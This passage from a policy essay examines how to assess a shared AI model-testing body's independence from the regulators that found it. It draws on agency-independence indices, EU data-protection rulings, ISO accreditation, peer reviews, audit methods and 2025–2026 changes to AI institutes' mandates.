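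They also estimated which concessions politicians find easy. Politicians find it easy to move control of the accounts to an audit office or limit how many times a board member can be reappointed, but much harder to give up all control over an agency's internal organisation. Because Gilardi spaces the scores evenly, founders can raise a score with a few easy concessions.

A reviewer assessing one body can't run this model, which needs many agencies, but can still use its findings. The reviewer can report powers separately, record where the statute doesn't address a question instead of scoring it 0, and check whether different weights change the result much. But I would keep the questions about appointment when reviewing a shared body. Hanretty and Koop found that it made no difference whether ministers or parliament made the appointments, which has little bearing on whether a board should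 consist of the founders' own officials.

### EU agencies and their many masters

EU agencies resemble a shared testing body more closely than national regulators do, because several institutions jointly create and control them. In *How Independent are EU Agencies?*, Wonka and Rittberger (2009) adapted Gilardi's questions to 29 agencies. They define formal independence as the powers an agency receives minus the controls kept by the institutions that oversee it. Their questions fall into four groups, covering the agency's mandate, its head, its board, and its organisation and decision-making. Scores ranged from 0.21, for the agencies dealing with the environment and with safety at work, to 0.64 for the European Training Foundation.

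Whether an agency can take binding decisions makes up a quarter of this score, so the objection about powers applies even more strongly. Wonka and Rittberger also count an agency as more independent when the Commission, the member states and the European Parliament share control over some aspect of it. An agency that answers to several bodies can play them off against each other, and they will find it harder to agree on cutting its budget or changing the law that governs it.

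It is reasonable to argue that having many founders protects a body's independence when the founders disagree, but they may all want the same awkward report softened. A reviewer should treat a large number of founders as a possible advantage, without awarding points for it automatically.

Ruffing and Weinrich updated the index in *Mapping the European administrative space*. Partly in response to Hanretty and Koop, they replaced the question about binding decisions with one about how far EU institutions can interfere in an agency's decisions. Their preliminary scores for 38 agencies range from 0.30 for the EU's translation centre to 0.79 for the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. The published version, *The European administrative space over time* (Ruffing, Weinrich and colleagues, 2024), covers 39 agencies from 1975 to 2022 and draws on 206 regulations and amendments.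 Overall independence stayed stable, although its separate dimensions varied a great deal.

Rittberger, Ruffing and colleagues (2024), in *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies*, split the same index in two. One half measures how freely an agency makes decisions, and the other measures how well the rules protect its decision-makers. The average across all agencies was 0.52 on each half. The European Medicines Agency and the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre have the same overall score, even though the medicines agency is strong on freedom to make decisions and weak on protecting decision-makers, while the cybersecurity centre is the reverse.

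### The founders are missing

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the largest current survey. *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues, 2025) covers 149 regulators of energy, communications, rail, air transport and water in 42 countries. The questions on independence concern a regulator's relationship with the executive, its staff and its budget. On a scale from 0 to 6, the OECD average for legal protection of independence rose only from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023, with water regulators at 4.39 and air transport regulators at 3.70.

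The OECD's questions cover influence from politicians and regulated companies. Gilardi's cover ministers and parliaments, and Ruffing and Weinrich deal only with the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament. Each choice suits its purpose, since a national regulator normally answers to a government and oversees an industry. A shared testing body also answers to other regulators, which may have approved the models it tests.

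This gap can lead an index to score a weakness as a strength. Ruffing and Weinrich give a board the top score of 1.00 for composition when only representatives of the member states can vote, because such a board keeps the EU institutions out. They state that they are not measuring independence from national governments. The European Banking Authority's board, which rejected the Danske Bank finding, fits the top-scoring description because only national supervisors voted on it. The authority also belongs to the group of agencies that Rittberger and colleagues found to be the most independent on both halves of the index.

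Gilardi's questions would capture part of the problem, because a body scores lower if its board members may hold another post in government. But only one of the 21 questions covers this, and it counts for a thirtieth of the total score.

### Questions to add

The reviewer can start with the existing questions, replacing "the government" with "a founder". Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether those who check an AI developer are paid by it or answerable to it, and the reviewer can ask the same about founders. Some risks, though, are missing from the older indices and need new questions.

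| Question | Where to look | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop or change a finding? | Statutes, board rules | Any founder alone | No founder |
| Who can hold back a report? | Statutes, confidentiality clauses | Any founder, without a time limit | Only the director, for a fixed period |
| Who can take a model off the test list? | Statutes, yearly programme | Any founder alone | No founder |
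| Does a founder vote on a model it has approved? | Rules on conflicts of interest | Yes | No |
| Who can recall an evaluator on loan? | Secondment agreements | The founder, at any time | Nobody before the agreed date |
| Can the body meet its commitments if its largest founder stops paying? | Budget, leases, grant letters | No | Yes |
| Who holds the access agreements and the computers? | Contracts with developers and cloud companies | One founder | The body |
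| Who can close the body? | Founding law or articles | Any founder alone | Parliament, or all the founders together |

Arrangements in between get 0.5, for example when founders can change a finding only by a vote. Two founders that answer to the same minister count as one.

The reviewer should record the clause that supports each answer. Two reviewers should score the documents separately and then compare, because one may read wording such as "the board shall be consulted" as a right to comment and the other as a veto. De Boer's *Formal independence index of European Union agencies* is a worked example, a public dataset that includes the coding guide, the underlying data and the software that produced the scores.

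### One body scored twice

Suppose five regulators in one country set up a testing body. The cabinet appoints its director for a single six-year term and can remove the director only for misconduct. The cabinet also appoints the five board members, but each founder nominates one from its own staff, who loses the seat on leaving that staff. The founders pay for everything and lend the evaluators. The table gives each group's score for independence, first from ministers and then from the founders.

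| Group | Against ministers | Against the founders | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 0.8 | 0.8 | None, because the founders have no say over the director |
| Board | 0.4 | 0.1 | Members work for the founders, who can remove them by moving them to another job |
| Relationship with those above | 0.6 | 0.3 | The law states independence from ministers only, and the board can overturn a finding with four votes |
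| Money and organisation | 0.3 | 0.2 | The founders can recall the evaluators |
| Powers | 0.5 | 0.5 | None, because the body shares its powers with parliament |
| **Average** | **0.52** | **0.38** | |

The board group's score for independence from ministers, for example, is the average of six answers. A four-year term scores 0.4, appointment by the whole cabinet 0.25, dismissal only for misconduct 0.67, and a duty to be independent of ministers 1. Members may hold other government posts and serve any number of terms, and each of these scores 0. The total is 2.32, so the average is 0.39.

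Only the four-year term still scores above zero for independence from the founders, at 0.4. The other five items score zero because each founder picks its own member and can remove that member at will, the member must hold a post with the founder, terms can be renewed without limit, and no one has to be independent of the founders. The average across the six items is 0.07.

The body scores 0.52 for independence from ministers, level with the average separate regulator in Gilardi's larger sample, and its founders could truthfully advertise this. Its score for independence from the founders is 0.38. If the reviewer leaves out powers, as Hanretty and Koop would, the score for independence from ministers hardly changes and the score for independence from the founders drops to 0.35.

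### What the average hides

Even the score of 0.38 overstates the body's independence. The founders' officials fill the board, which can overturn findings, so the director's excellent terms offer little protection.

Suppose the founders dislike the low score, so they give the director perfect terms and the body sole charge of testing rules. The scores for both groups rise to 1.0. The five scores against the founders are now 1.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 1.0, and the average is back at 0.52, although the founders have not changed the board, the money or the loans.

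A single clause can greatly weaken a body's independence but barely change its total score. If the founders changed the rules so that any one of them could overturn any finding, the score for the question on this power would fall from 0.33 to 0. That is one of four questions in one of five groups, so the total would fall only from 0.38 to 0.36.

A reviewer could multiply the five group scores and take the fifth root, which penalises low scores more heavily than averaging does. With the rounded scores in the table, this gives 0.49 for independence from ministers and 0.30 for independence from the founders. A zero in any group would make the result zero. But a reader can't tell from the combined score which part of the body needs repair.

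A minimum score for each group is easier to explain. With a minimum of 0.3, the body passes in all five groups for independence from ministers. For independence from the founders, it fails on the board and on money, whatever happens to the director's terms, so the founders know what they have to fix.

Adding a sentence that tells board members to be independent of the founders, and limiting members to one renewal, would be enough to pass. The board's answers would then add up to 1.9 and average 0.32. But the members would still be the founders' employees, and the founders could remove them at any time.

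The reviewer therefore needs a few questions on which a 0 fails the body regardless of its other scores. The best candidates are whether one founder can stop or change a finding, whether it can hold back a report indefinitely, and whether it can remove the director or an evaluator during a test. The invented body fails because founders can recall evaluators at any time. A review should give the pass-or-fail result and the lowest group score before any average.

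### "Complete independence" in the EU courts

The EU's 1995 data protection law required national data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". The Court of Justice decided what those words meant, without using scores, in three cases that the Commission brought against member states.

Germany's regional governments supervised the regional authorities that checked how companies handled personal data. Germany argued that these authorities only had to be independent of the companies they checked. In C-518/07, decided in 2010, the Court ruled that they had to be free of any outside influence, direct or indirect, including from the state. The risk of interference was enough, even if the Commission could not show that a government had ever interfered, because officials might anticipate what the government wanted and decide accordingly, which the Court called "prior compliance".

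The Court noted that a regional government might have an interest in a case, for example because it took part in the data processing or wanted to protect a company important to the local economy. A regulator that has approved a chatbot is in a similar position. Germany also objected that authorities independent of ministers would lack democratic control. The Court replied that parliament or government could still appoint the authorities' leaders, the law could define their powers, and the authorities could report to parliament.

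Austria's law banned anyone from giving instructions to its data protection commission. In C-614/10, decided in 2012, the Court ruled that this ban was necessary but not enough for independence. The federal official who ran the commission's daily business remained under a superior in the civil service. The commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, which supplied its staff and equipment. The Chancellor also had an unconditional right to information about the commission's work.

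The shared staff mattered for two reasons. The Chancellery supervised them and could influence their careers, so they had reason to avoid displeasing it. The commission also had to check the Chancellery's own use of personal data, and the public could hardly trust those checks when the Chancellery supplied the staff. The Court accepted that the commission could be funded through a ministry, without a separate budget line, provided that the arrangement for staff and equipment did not compromise its independence.

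Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority at the start of 2012, more than two and a half years before the commissioner's six-year term was due to end. In C-288/12, decided in 2014, the Court accepted that a country may reorganise its authorities, but not in a way that cuts short a term of office. Otherwise the threat of a reorganisation would be enough to make a commissioner wary of displeasing the government.

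The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 law in 2018, explicitly requires each data protection authority to have staff whom it chooses and directs, and a separate, public annual budget.

None of this binds an AI testing body, and the AI Act requires only that national authorities act independently, impartially and without bias. But the three judgments make a good legal test of independence from founders, stricter than any of the indices. Under the German ruling, the reviewer asks whether a founder could influence a finding, and ignores assurances that none ever has. Under the Austrian ruling, the reviewer looks at who employs and promotes the testers. Under the Hungarian ruling, the reviewer checks whether the founders could remove the director by merging the body with another.

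The invented body would fail the German and Austrian tests. Its result on the Hungarian test would depend on whether its statute protected the director's term in a reorganisation. AISI Deutschland and France's INESIA, which both rely on their members' staff, would probably fail the Austrian test too. Failing would not make them unlawful, since no law requires them to pass it, and a body whose founders rely on joint control under procurement law could hardly meet the standard anyway.

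### What accreditation can add

The other ready-made test is accreditation. A testing or inspection body can ask a national accreditation body to assess it against an international standard and recheck it regularly. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine a product, process or installation and often rely on professional judgement. Counting how many of 200 phishing requests a model answers is laboratory work, while deciding whether the safeguards around a hospital chatbot are adequate is closer to inspection.

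The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies into types by how separate they are from the parties with an interest in the items they inspect.

| Type | Position | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Independent of everyone who designs, makes, supplies, buys, owns, uses or maintains the items | A public institute with no stake in any model |
| B | A separate, identifiable part of an organisation involved with the items, inspecting only for that organisation | A developer's own test department |
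| C | An identifiable part of such an organisation, but not necessarily a separate one, which may also inspect for others | A cloud company that sells models and also tests customers' models |

A type C body must keep inspection separate from its other work, and no one may inspect an item they made. Type B and C bodies can do honest work, but an outsider should know which type of body produced a report.

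A shared body could probably qualify as type A even if its founders voted on every finding, because a founding regulator neither makes nor sells models. The reviewer can close this gap by adapting a rule from the type A conditions. When an inspection body has the same owners as a manufacturer, the rule accepts the link only if those owners cannot influence the result of an inspection. If the rule referred to "founders that have approved the model" instead of the manufacturer, it would exclude the invented body.

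ISO/IEC 17025 does not sort laboratories into types by their independence. Under its 2017 edition, a laboratory must keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including risks from its own relationships and those of its staff. If it finds one, it must be able to show how it removes or reduces the risk. The standard's examples of relationships include ownership, governance, shared resources, finances and contracts, which cover most of the ways founders could influence a laboratory.

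A shared body could keep a register of the risks its founders pose to its independence. One entry might record that the medicines regulator approved a chatbot on this year's test list, pays 25% of the budget and has lent two evaluators. The entry would also describe the body's response, such as assigning the test to other evaluators and having an outside team repeat it. A reviewer could check the register against the test list, and would have reason for concern if a body with five founders had recorded no risks.

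Accreditation also covers competence, which the indices don't measure. A laboratory has to show that its methods work, estimate how uncertain its results are, and compare them with other laboratories' results where it can.

The protection has limits. The standard lets a laboratory reduce a risk instead of removing it, so assessors may accept a founder's vote if the paperwork around it is good. Accreditation applies to named types of test, so a body would need a flexible scope to update its methods between assessors' visits.

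The accreditor may also depend on a founder. In the EU each country has a single national accreditation body, and a laboratory normally has to use the one where it is based. Germany's, DAkkS, is a company owned in equal thirds by the federal government, the regional states and industry. If the federal government founded a testing body in Berlin, it would partly own the organisation that vouched for that body's impartiality. European accreditation bodies review one another's work, which helps. Founders could also invite an accreditor from a country outside the group to send an assessor, and publish the assessor's findings.

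## Assessing independence in practice

A director's legal protection does not determine whether they will give in to a founder. To assess a body's independence, a reviewer has to look at what it did over several years, especially when a founder would have preferred something else. Political scientists have studied ordinary regulators this way and found that statutes are a poor guide to conduct.

### Formal and actual independence in 16 regulators

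Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, examined how far European regulators' actual independence follows from their formal independence. On Maggetti's definition, a regulator is independent in practice if it forms its own preferences and can act on them without outside restrictions. Seven indicators measure this in relation to politicians:

- how often people move between the regulator and politics
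- how often the regulator and politicians are in contact
- how much politicians influence its budget
- how much they influence its internal organisation
- whether they appoint its leaders for party reasons
- how politically vulnerable it is
- how much outsiders influence its regulatory decisions

A reviewer can ask the same questions about a shared body's founders, replacing loyalty to a party with loyalty to the founder that nominated the person.

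Gilardi and Maggetti plot both kinds of independence for 16 regulators of finance, telecoms and competition in ten countries. The line that fits them best is

*actual independence* = 0.32 + 0.37 × *formal independence*

The standard error of the slope is 0.43, so the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.55 to 1.29. That range includes both no link and a one-for-one link between formal and actual independence. Formal independence accounts for only 5% of the variation in actual independence. If the estimated slope were correct, a body that raised its formal score from 0.38 to 0.52 would gain about 0.05 in actual independence.

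Good statutes are neither sufficient nor necessary for independence in practice. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator scored lower in practice than on paper, while Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and Sweden's competition authority scored higher.

The study probably understates how much statutes affect independence in practice. All 16 regulators already had legal independence, with formal scores mostly between 0.4 and 0.7. A sample that included ministry departments would probably show a stronger link between formal and actual independence.

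Two other findings matter for a shared testing body. Older regulators tended to be more independent of politicians, so a reviewer should expect a new body to be less independent at first and should assess it again later. Regulators also seemed unable to serve both politicians and the companies they regulated, as those with little independence from politicians tended to have more from companies. A testing body that is tough on developers may therefore still be doing what its founders want.

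### Which records to request

The body's statutes need to give the reviewer a right to see its files and its correspondence with the founders. Each record is useful mainly for comparing how the body treats matters a founder cares about with how it treats other matters.

| Record | Possible sign of a founder's influence | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and minutes | A founder opposes findings only on models it has approved | The evidence on those models was weaker |
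| Drafts and final reports | A result or summary softens after a founder comments, with no new evidence | The draft contained a factual error |
| Budget requests and awards | A founder cuts its contribution after an awkward report | The founder cut all its grants equally |
| Publication dates | Late reports mostly concern founders' models | The developer was fixing a security hole |
| Staff moves | A founder recalls or fails to promote an evaluator after an adverse finding | The loan had reached its agreed end |
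| Proposed and final test lists | Models that founders have approved rarely reach the final list | Few people use those models |

Drafts are probably the most valuable evidence of a testing body's independence. A draft might report that a model helped with 22 of 200 phishing requests, including ten that it only partly refused. If the final report gives 12, the reviewer should find out who proposed leaving out those ten and whether the rule for scoring partial refusals existed before the test.

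*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes useful limits on developers' influence over the evaluators who work with them. The developer gets a fixed time to point out factual errors and may redact only narrowly defined material. The evaluator keeps editorial control and explains whether any redaction affects the conclusions. To apply these limits to a founder, the reviewer can sort every change between draft and final report into factual corrections, redactions and changes of judgement. A change of judgement that follows a founder's comment needs a written reason from the evaluator.

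Founders' comments that all push towards a milder report are not suspicious in themselves, because people rarely complain about errors in their favour. A better test of independence is whether the evidence supported the changes that the body accepted.

A simple calculation can help show whether publication delays fall on founders' models more often than chance would explain. For example, a body might have published 20 reports, six of them on models that a founder had approved, and released four of the 20 late. If the delays were random, all four late reports would concern those six models about 0.3% of the time, because only 15 of the 4,845 ways to pick four reports from 20 use the six alone. Three or more of the late reports would concern those models about 6% of the time, so finding exactly three would be much weaker evidence.

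Even the stronger result could have an ordinary cause, because bad results take longer to check and founders' models may have done badly. A fair test would compare reports on founders' models with reports of equally bad results for models that no founder had approved.

Self-censorship is likely to be visible only in the body's test list. If evaluators know that testing a certain chatbot will anger a medicines regulator, they may never propose the test, which leaves no draft, vote or delay to examine. A reviewer can independently list the most widely used models and ask why any that the body's founders had approved are missing from the test list.

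### Whom to interview

Informal pressure, such as a friendly phone call, leaves no written record, so the reviewer also has to interview people. The reviewer, not the director, should choose the interviewees and should promise them confidentiality. Evaluators who have left the body are probably the most candid. Those who were on loan and have returned to a founding government know more about how it applies pressure, but they have careers to protect.

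The founders' officials can explain what they did with the drafts they received. Developers may know whether someone asked them to deliver a model late, and outside translators can say whether anyone changed their marks.

Specific questions work better than general ones. People tend to answer yes to "Did you feel independent?", whereas the answer to "Who asked you to move this paragraph to the appendix?" is a name, which the reviewer can check against the emails.

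### What a run of agreement can prove

If a body has published 20 reports without ever contradicting a founder, that record alone does not show whether the founders have captured it or were right each time.

Let *p* be the true rate at which the body's reports contradict a founder. If the reports are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none in 20 is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is the 95% upper bound:

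*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The true rate of contradiction could be as high as 14%, or about one report in seven. With 100 reports and no contradiction, the bound would fall to 3%. The bound would rise if some of the reports could not have contradicted anyone. If founders had taken a position on only six of the 20 models, only six reports would count, and the bound would be 39%.

A true contradiction rate of zero would not prove capture either, since the founders may have made sound decisions. The reviewer's conclusion should depend on how often an independent body would have contradicted them. The table is based on the assumptions that a captured body never contradicts a founder and that the reviewer initially gave capture a 20% chance.

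| Rate at which an independent body would contradict a founder | Its chance of a clean run of 20 | Reviewer's new estimate that the body is captured |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 27% |
| 5% | 36% | 41% |
| 10% | 12% | 67% |
| 20% | 1% | 96% |

The same 20 reports are therefore almost no evidence of bias if founders rarely err, but strong evidence of it if they err often. Someone outside the body has to repeat some of the tests to estimate how often founders err. An outside team could also re-mark a sample of the original answers without knowing which founder had approved which model. If its marks were harsher than the body's only on founders' models, that would suggest the body had favoured founders, which a count of agreements could not show.

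Adverse findings are better evidence of independence, but their value depends on how serious the consequences are for the founder. A captured body can easily criticise a founder's slow paperwork, and may even want to, since mild criticism in an annual report makes the body look independent. It will rarely publish a finding that forces the founder to withdraw an approval and explain itself to parliament.

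With invented but reasonable rates, an independent body might publish mild criticism in 30% of its reports and a captured one in 20%. A reviewer who initially put the probability of capture at 20% would lower it only to 14% after seeing one such report. If an independent body published a finding against its own interests in 5% of reports and a captured one in 0.5%, one such report would lower the probability from 20% to about 2%.

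When a body publishes a finding against one of its founders, the reviewer should check that the finding harmed the founder and that the founder objected before publication. Criticism of a chatbot does no harm to a founder that had already decided to drop it. A harmful finding is also mainly evidence of the body's independence from the founder it harmed. Four large founders may be happy to let the body embarrass a small fifth one, so the reviewer should count these findings separately for each founder.

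A finding that pleases the government can be correct and still tell a reviewer little about whether the testing body is independent. In September 2025 the American institute, CAISI, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. This may well have been true, but the administration would have welcomed the finding even if it were not.

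### Who should do the review

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability in which somebody can observe the conduct, require an explanation, and impose consequences. No single kind of reviewer does all three well for a shared testing body.

| Reviewer | Can it judge the testing? | Can it detect a founder's pressure? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
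| Founders | Partly | Yes, but they may be the ones applying it | They judge themselves |
| Accreditor | Yes, for named types of test | Only if the body records it | It may accept good paperwork |
| Peers from other testing bodies | Yes | Sometimes | They may want leniency in return |
| Outside panel | Only with expert help | Yes, if it can read founders' files | It depends on whoever appoints it |

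The medicines laboratories that accept one another's vaccine tests audit one another. In these mutual joint audits, organised by the European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines & HealthCare, auditors from laboratories in other countries check a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025 and the network's own guidelines. The detailed reports normally stay confidential. The audits give a Portuguese authority good reason to trust a Belgian certificate, but they concentrate on competence and quality management, so a laboratory could pass even if a minister had put pressure on its head.

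The International Atomic Energy Agency's reviews of nuclear regulators directly assess their independence. A government invites the review, and its regulator first assesses itself. Then a team of mostly senior regulators from other countries spends up to two weeks interviewing staff, reading documents and watching inspections. The team compares the regulator with the agency's safety standards, which require regulators to be effectively independent in their safety decisions. Its report lists recommendations, suggestions and good practices, and a follow-up team checks progress some years later. The host government can keep the report confidential, though many are public. EU law requires member states to invite an international peer review at least every ten years.

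These reviews can get independence badly wrong. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The review team that visited in 2007 judged the agency effectively independent of the ministry's promotional arm and suggested making this clearer in law. After the Fukushima accident, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the regulators' independence from ministries and power companies was a mockery.

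A peer review assessed BaFin's independence better. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, the European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed BaFin's supervision of the company. It found that BaFin's frequent, detailed reports to the finance ministry, sometimes made before BaFin acted, had increased the risk of influence. More than a decade earlier, BaFin was one of the regulators that scored higher for independence in practice than on paper in Maggetti's data.

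The two reviews differ in several ways, but the most likely reason the European one got a better result is that its team followed one scandal through the files, while the Japanese review was a general visit. Peers who assess a testing body should likewise choose a few awkward tests and trace each one from the request for the model to the published report.

Peer assessment is also difficult in AI because there are few peers. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff share social networks and ways of thinking about risk. Most of a shared body's peers would come from the ten members of the international network. Those members' institutes work together, and some of their governments might be founders of the body. At least half of a peer team should come from countries that have no stake in the body.

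An outside panel is best placed to assess how much founding countries influence a testing body. The European Court of Auditors found evidence of lobbying in the European Banking Authority's Danske Bank case because it could read the files and did not answer to the supervisors concerned. The founding countries' national audit offices could jointly appoint such a panel, with a fixed term and a budget that no founder controls.

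The panel could choose cases as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, by examining a mixture of randomly selected tests, tests with serious consequences, and tests that had drawn a credible complaint. Random selection matters because a body that knows which files the panel will read can tidy them. Each review would end in one of three documented decisions: accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient. The panel should also be able to order a repeat test, so that its judgement has consequences.

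Founders can still legitimately review how the body spends money and whether its reports are useful to them. They should comment on the panel's draft under the same limits that apply to their comments on any test report. The testing itself still needs a competent review by peers or an accreditor, because independence does not guarantee good work. Gilardi and Maggetti cite Britain's former Financial Services Authority, which was independent both formally and in practice, employed over 2,500 people, and still failed to prevent the financial crisis.

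### What AEF-1 and California's law leave out

The existing independence checklists for AI testing deal with evaluators' ties to developers. One standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. AEF-1 addresses these problems with minimum conditions for each evaluation and a rule that people should not take part if they or their close relatives hold shares in the company under evaluation.

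AEF-1 tests the working conditions for each evaluation, which the older indices of independence do not. A shared body with an excellent statute could fail it if it had only four days with a model. The standard is also easy to adapt, for example by adding a rule that excludes from a test anyone who helped a founder approve the model.

But Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. AEF-1 examines one evaluation at a time, while Adan and colleagues ask whether the arrangements behind it can last. A body could meet every condition while using a founder's computers, then lose them a month later because of what it wrote. A reviewer should therefore apply AEF-1 to individual tests and examine contracts, budgets and staffing to judge whether the arrangements can last.

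*Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things that an evaluation report should explain: who the auditors are, the scope, the method, the auditors' access to resources, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. Most of the reports it examined omitted crucial context such as auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. A shared body could add a short entry to each report, stating which founders had approved the model, paid for the test or lent evaluators for it.

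California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law on 9 September 2026, reflects the same concern with developers. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", private or academic auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an auditor is free of operational or management dependence on the party it assesses. That party may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest.

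Two rules for designated auditors would help anyone reviewing a shared body. The auditors must report every year on changes to their governance or funding that bear on their independence. If they submit a redacted document, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A reviewer could then compare the two versions years later.

The criteria don't cover independence from whoever set up the auditor. If a banking supervisor and a medicines regulator created a non-profit company and could dismiss its director at will, it could still meet the law's requirement of full independence from the developer. A public agency might not qualify at all, because the law lists people, partnerships, academic institutions, non-profits and corporations as possible auditors. The law also defines an audit as a review of a company's internal controls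 for complying with state law, which is narrower than testing what a model does. Illinois, where annual audits become compulsory in 2028, similarly requires auditors to be financially independent of the developers.

California's designation is voluntary, and no developer has to hire a designated auditor. According to the digests on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), certification under an earlier version of the bill would have given developers a presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits, and a later version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but not conclusive. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with its own independence standards, according to CIO Dive.

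Dropping the commission left designation to an ordinary state agency. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that protecting a designating body from political shifts may be wise. Such protection would matter even more if Californian regulators founded a testing body, because one part of the state government would then be approving a body that another part had created.

### When founders change the mandate

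Founders who dislike a body's findings can change its job without altering any of its reports. Regulators have some experience of this. Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation* suggested that Europe's independent regulators were well protected from politicians, based on the role of party politics in appointments and how long leaders kept their posts. Rangoni and Thatcher's *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (2022) describes how national politicians politicised such regulators after giving them their powers.

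The UK and the US both changed their AI institutes' mandates in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June the US Commerce Department announced that its AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Abdu and Jacobs, writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, quote the department's description of the new centre as "pro-innovation, pro-science" and note that evaluations would be central to its work.

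Narrowing a testing body's mandate can reduce its adverse findings even if nobody interferes with a test. Suppose a body publishes 20 reports a year, five of them on whether AI systems discriminate when deciding welfare claims, and its founders use such systems. If the founders remove discrimination from the mandate, the reports most awkward for them disappear, while evaluators can still write freely about biological weapons. A reviewer should therefore count adverse findings by subject before and after the change.

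The timing and effects of a change are the best guide to its purpose. A reviewer would ask whether it followed an adverse report, whether it stopped tests already under way, whether all the founders agreed to it, and whether the institute kept its budget and staff. In Britain the change came seven months after a general election, and the institute kept a large budget and its testing staff. That looks more like a new government changing priorities than punishing the institute for a finding. The American change also followed a change of government, and the centre's yearly budget stayed the same. Neither case is evidence of a suppressed report, but both show that one government could redefine the institute's purpose by itself.

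The American role in the international network's joint exercises also shrank. The United States co-led the pilot but missed the third exercise, which came a few weeks after the institute became CAISI. Political withdrawal would explain the change, but so would disruption from the reorganisation or a decision that the exercise was a poor use of about ten people's time. A reviewer would need the invitation, the reply and the centre's work plan from that spring to determine which explanation is right.

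The United States was still a member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in July 2026, according to the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The third exercise went ahead with the other nine members. A national institute could not have gone ahead if its only government had lost interest.

Defenders of these changes can reply that elected governments are entitled to redirect the bodies they fund. Voters had just replaced the governments in both countries, and choosing between research on bias and research on cyberattacks requires a political judgment about which harms matter most. Taxpayers also have no duty to fund every test that an expert thinks worthwhile. An institute that kept its old priorities against the wishes of parliament would be hard to defend, even if its scientists were right.

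A government may legitimately change its institute's priorities, but the change can still reduce the institute's independence, and a reviewer who records the reduction isn't accusing anyone of misconduct. If a government publicly announces, before the next year's work begins, that its institute will stop studying bias, voters can judge that choice. If it makes the same announcement a week before the institute is due to publish a report on bias in the government's own welfare system, and the institute then shelves the report, the government has suppressed a finding. A rule could separate the two cases by applying new mandates only to tests that have not started and requiring the institute to finish and publish the rest.

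The democratic argument for letting an elected government direct a body it funds is also weaker when several governments share that body. The Portuguese government answers to Portuguese voters, who cannot authorise it to redirect other governments' money. It can leave, or it can give the agreed notice and stop paying for work it no longer wants. The founders should decide jointly on any change to what the body does for everyone, and publish their reasons with the director's opinion attached.
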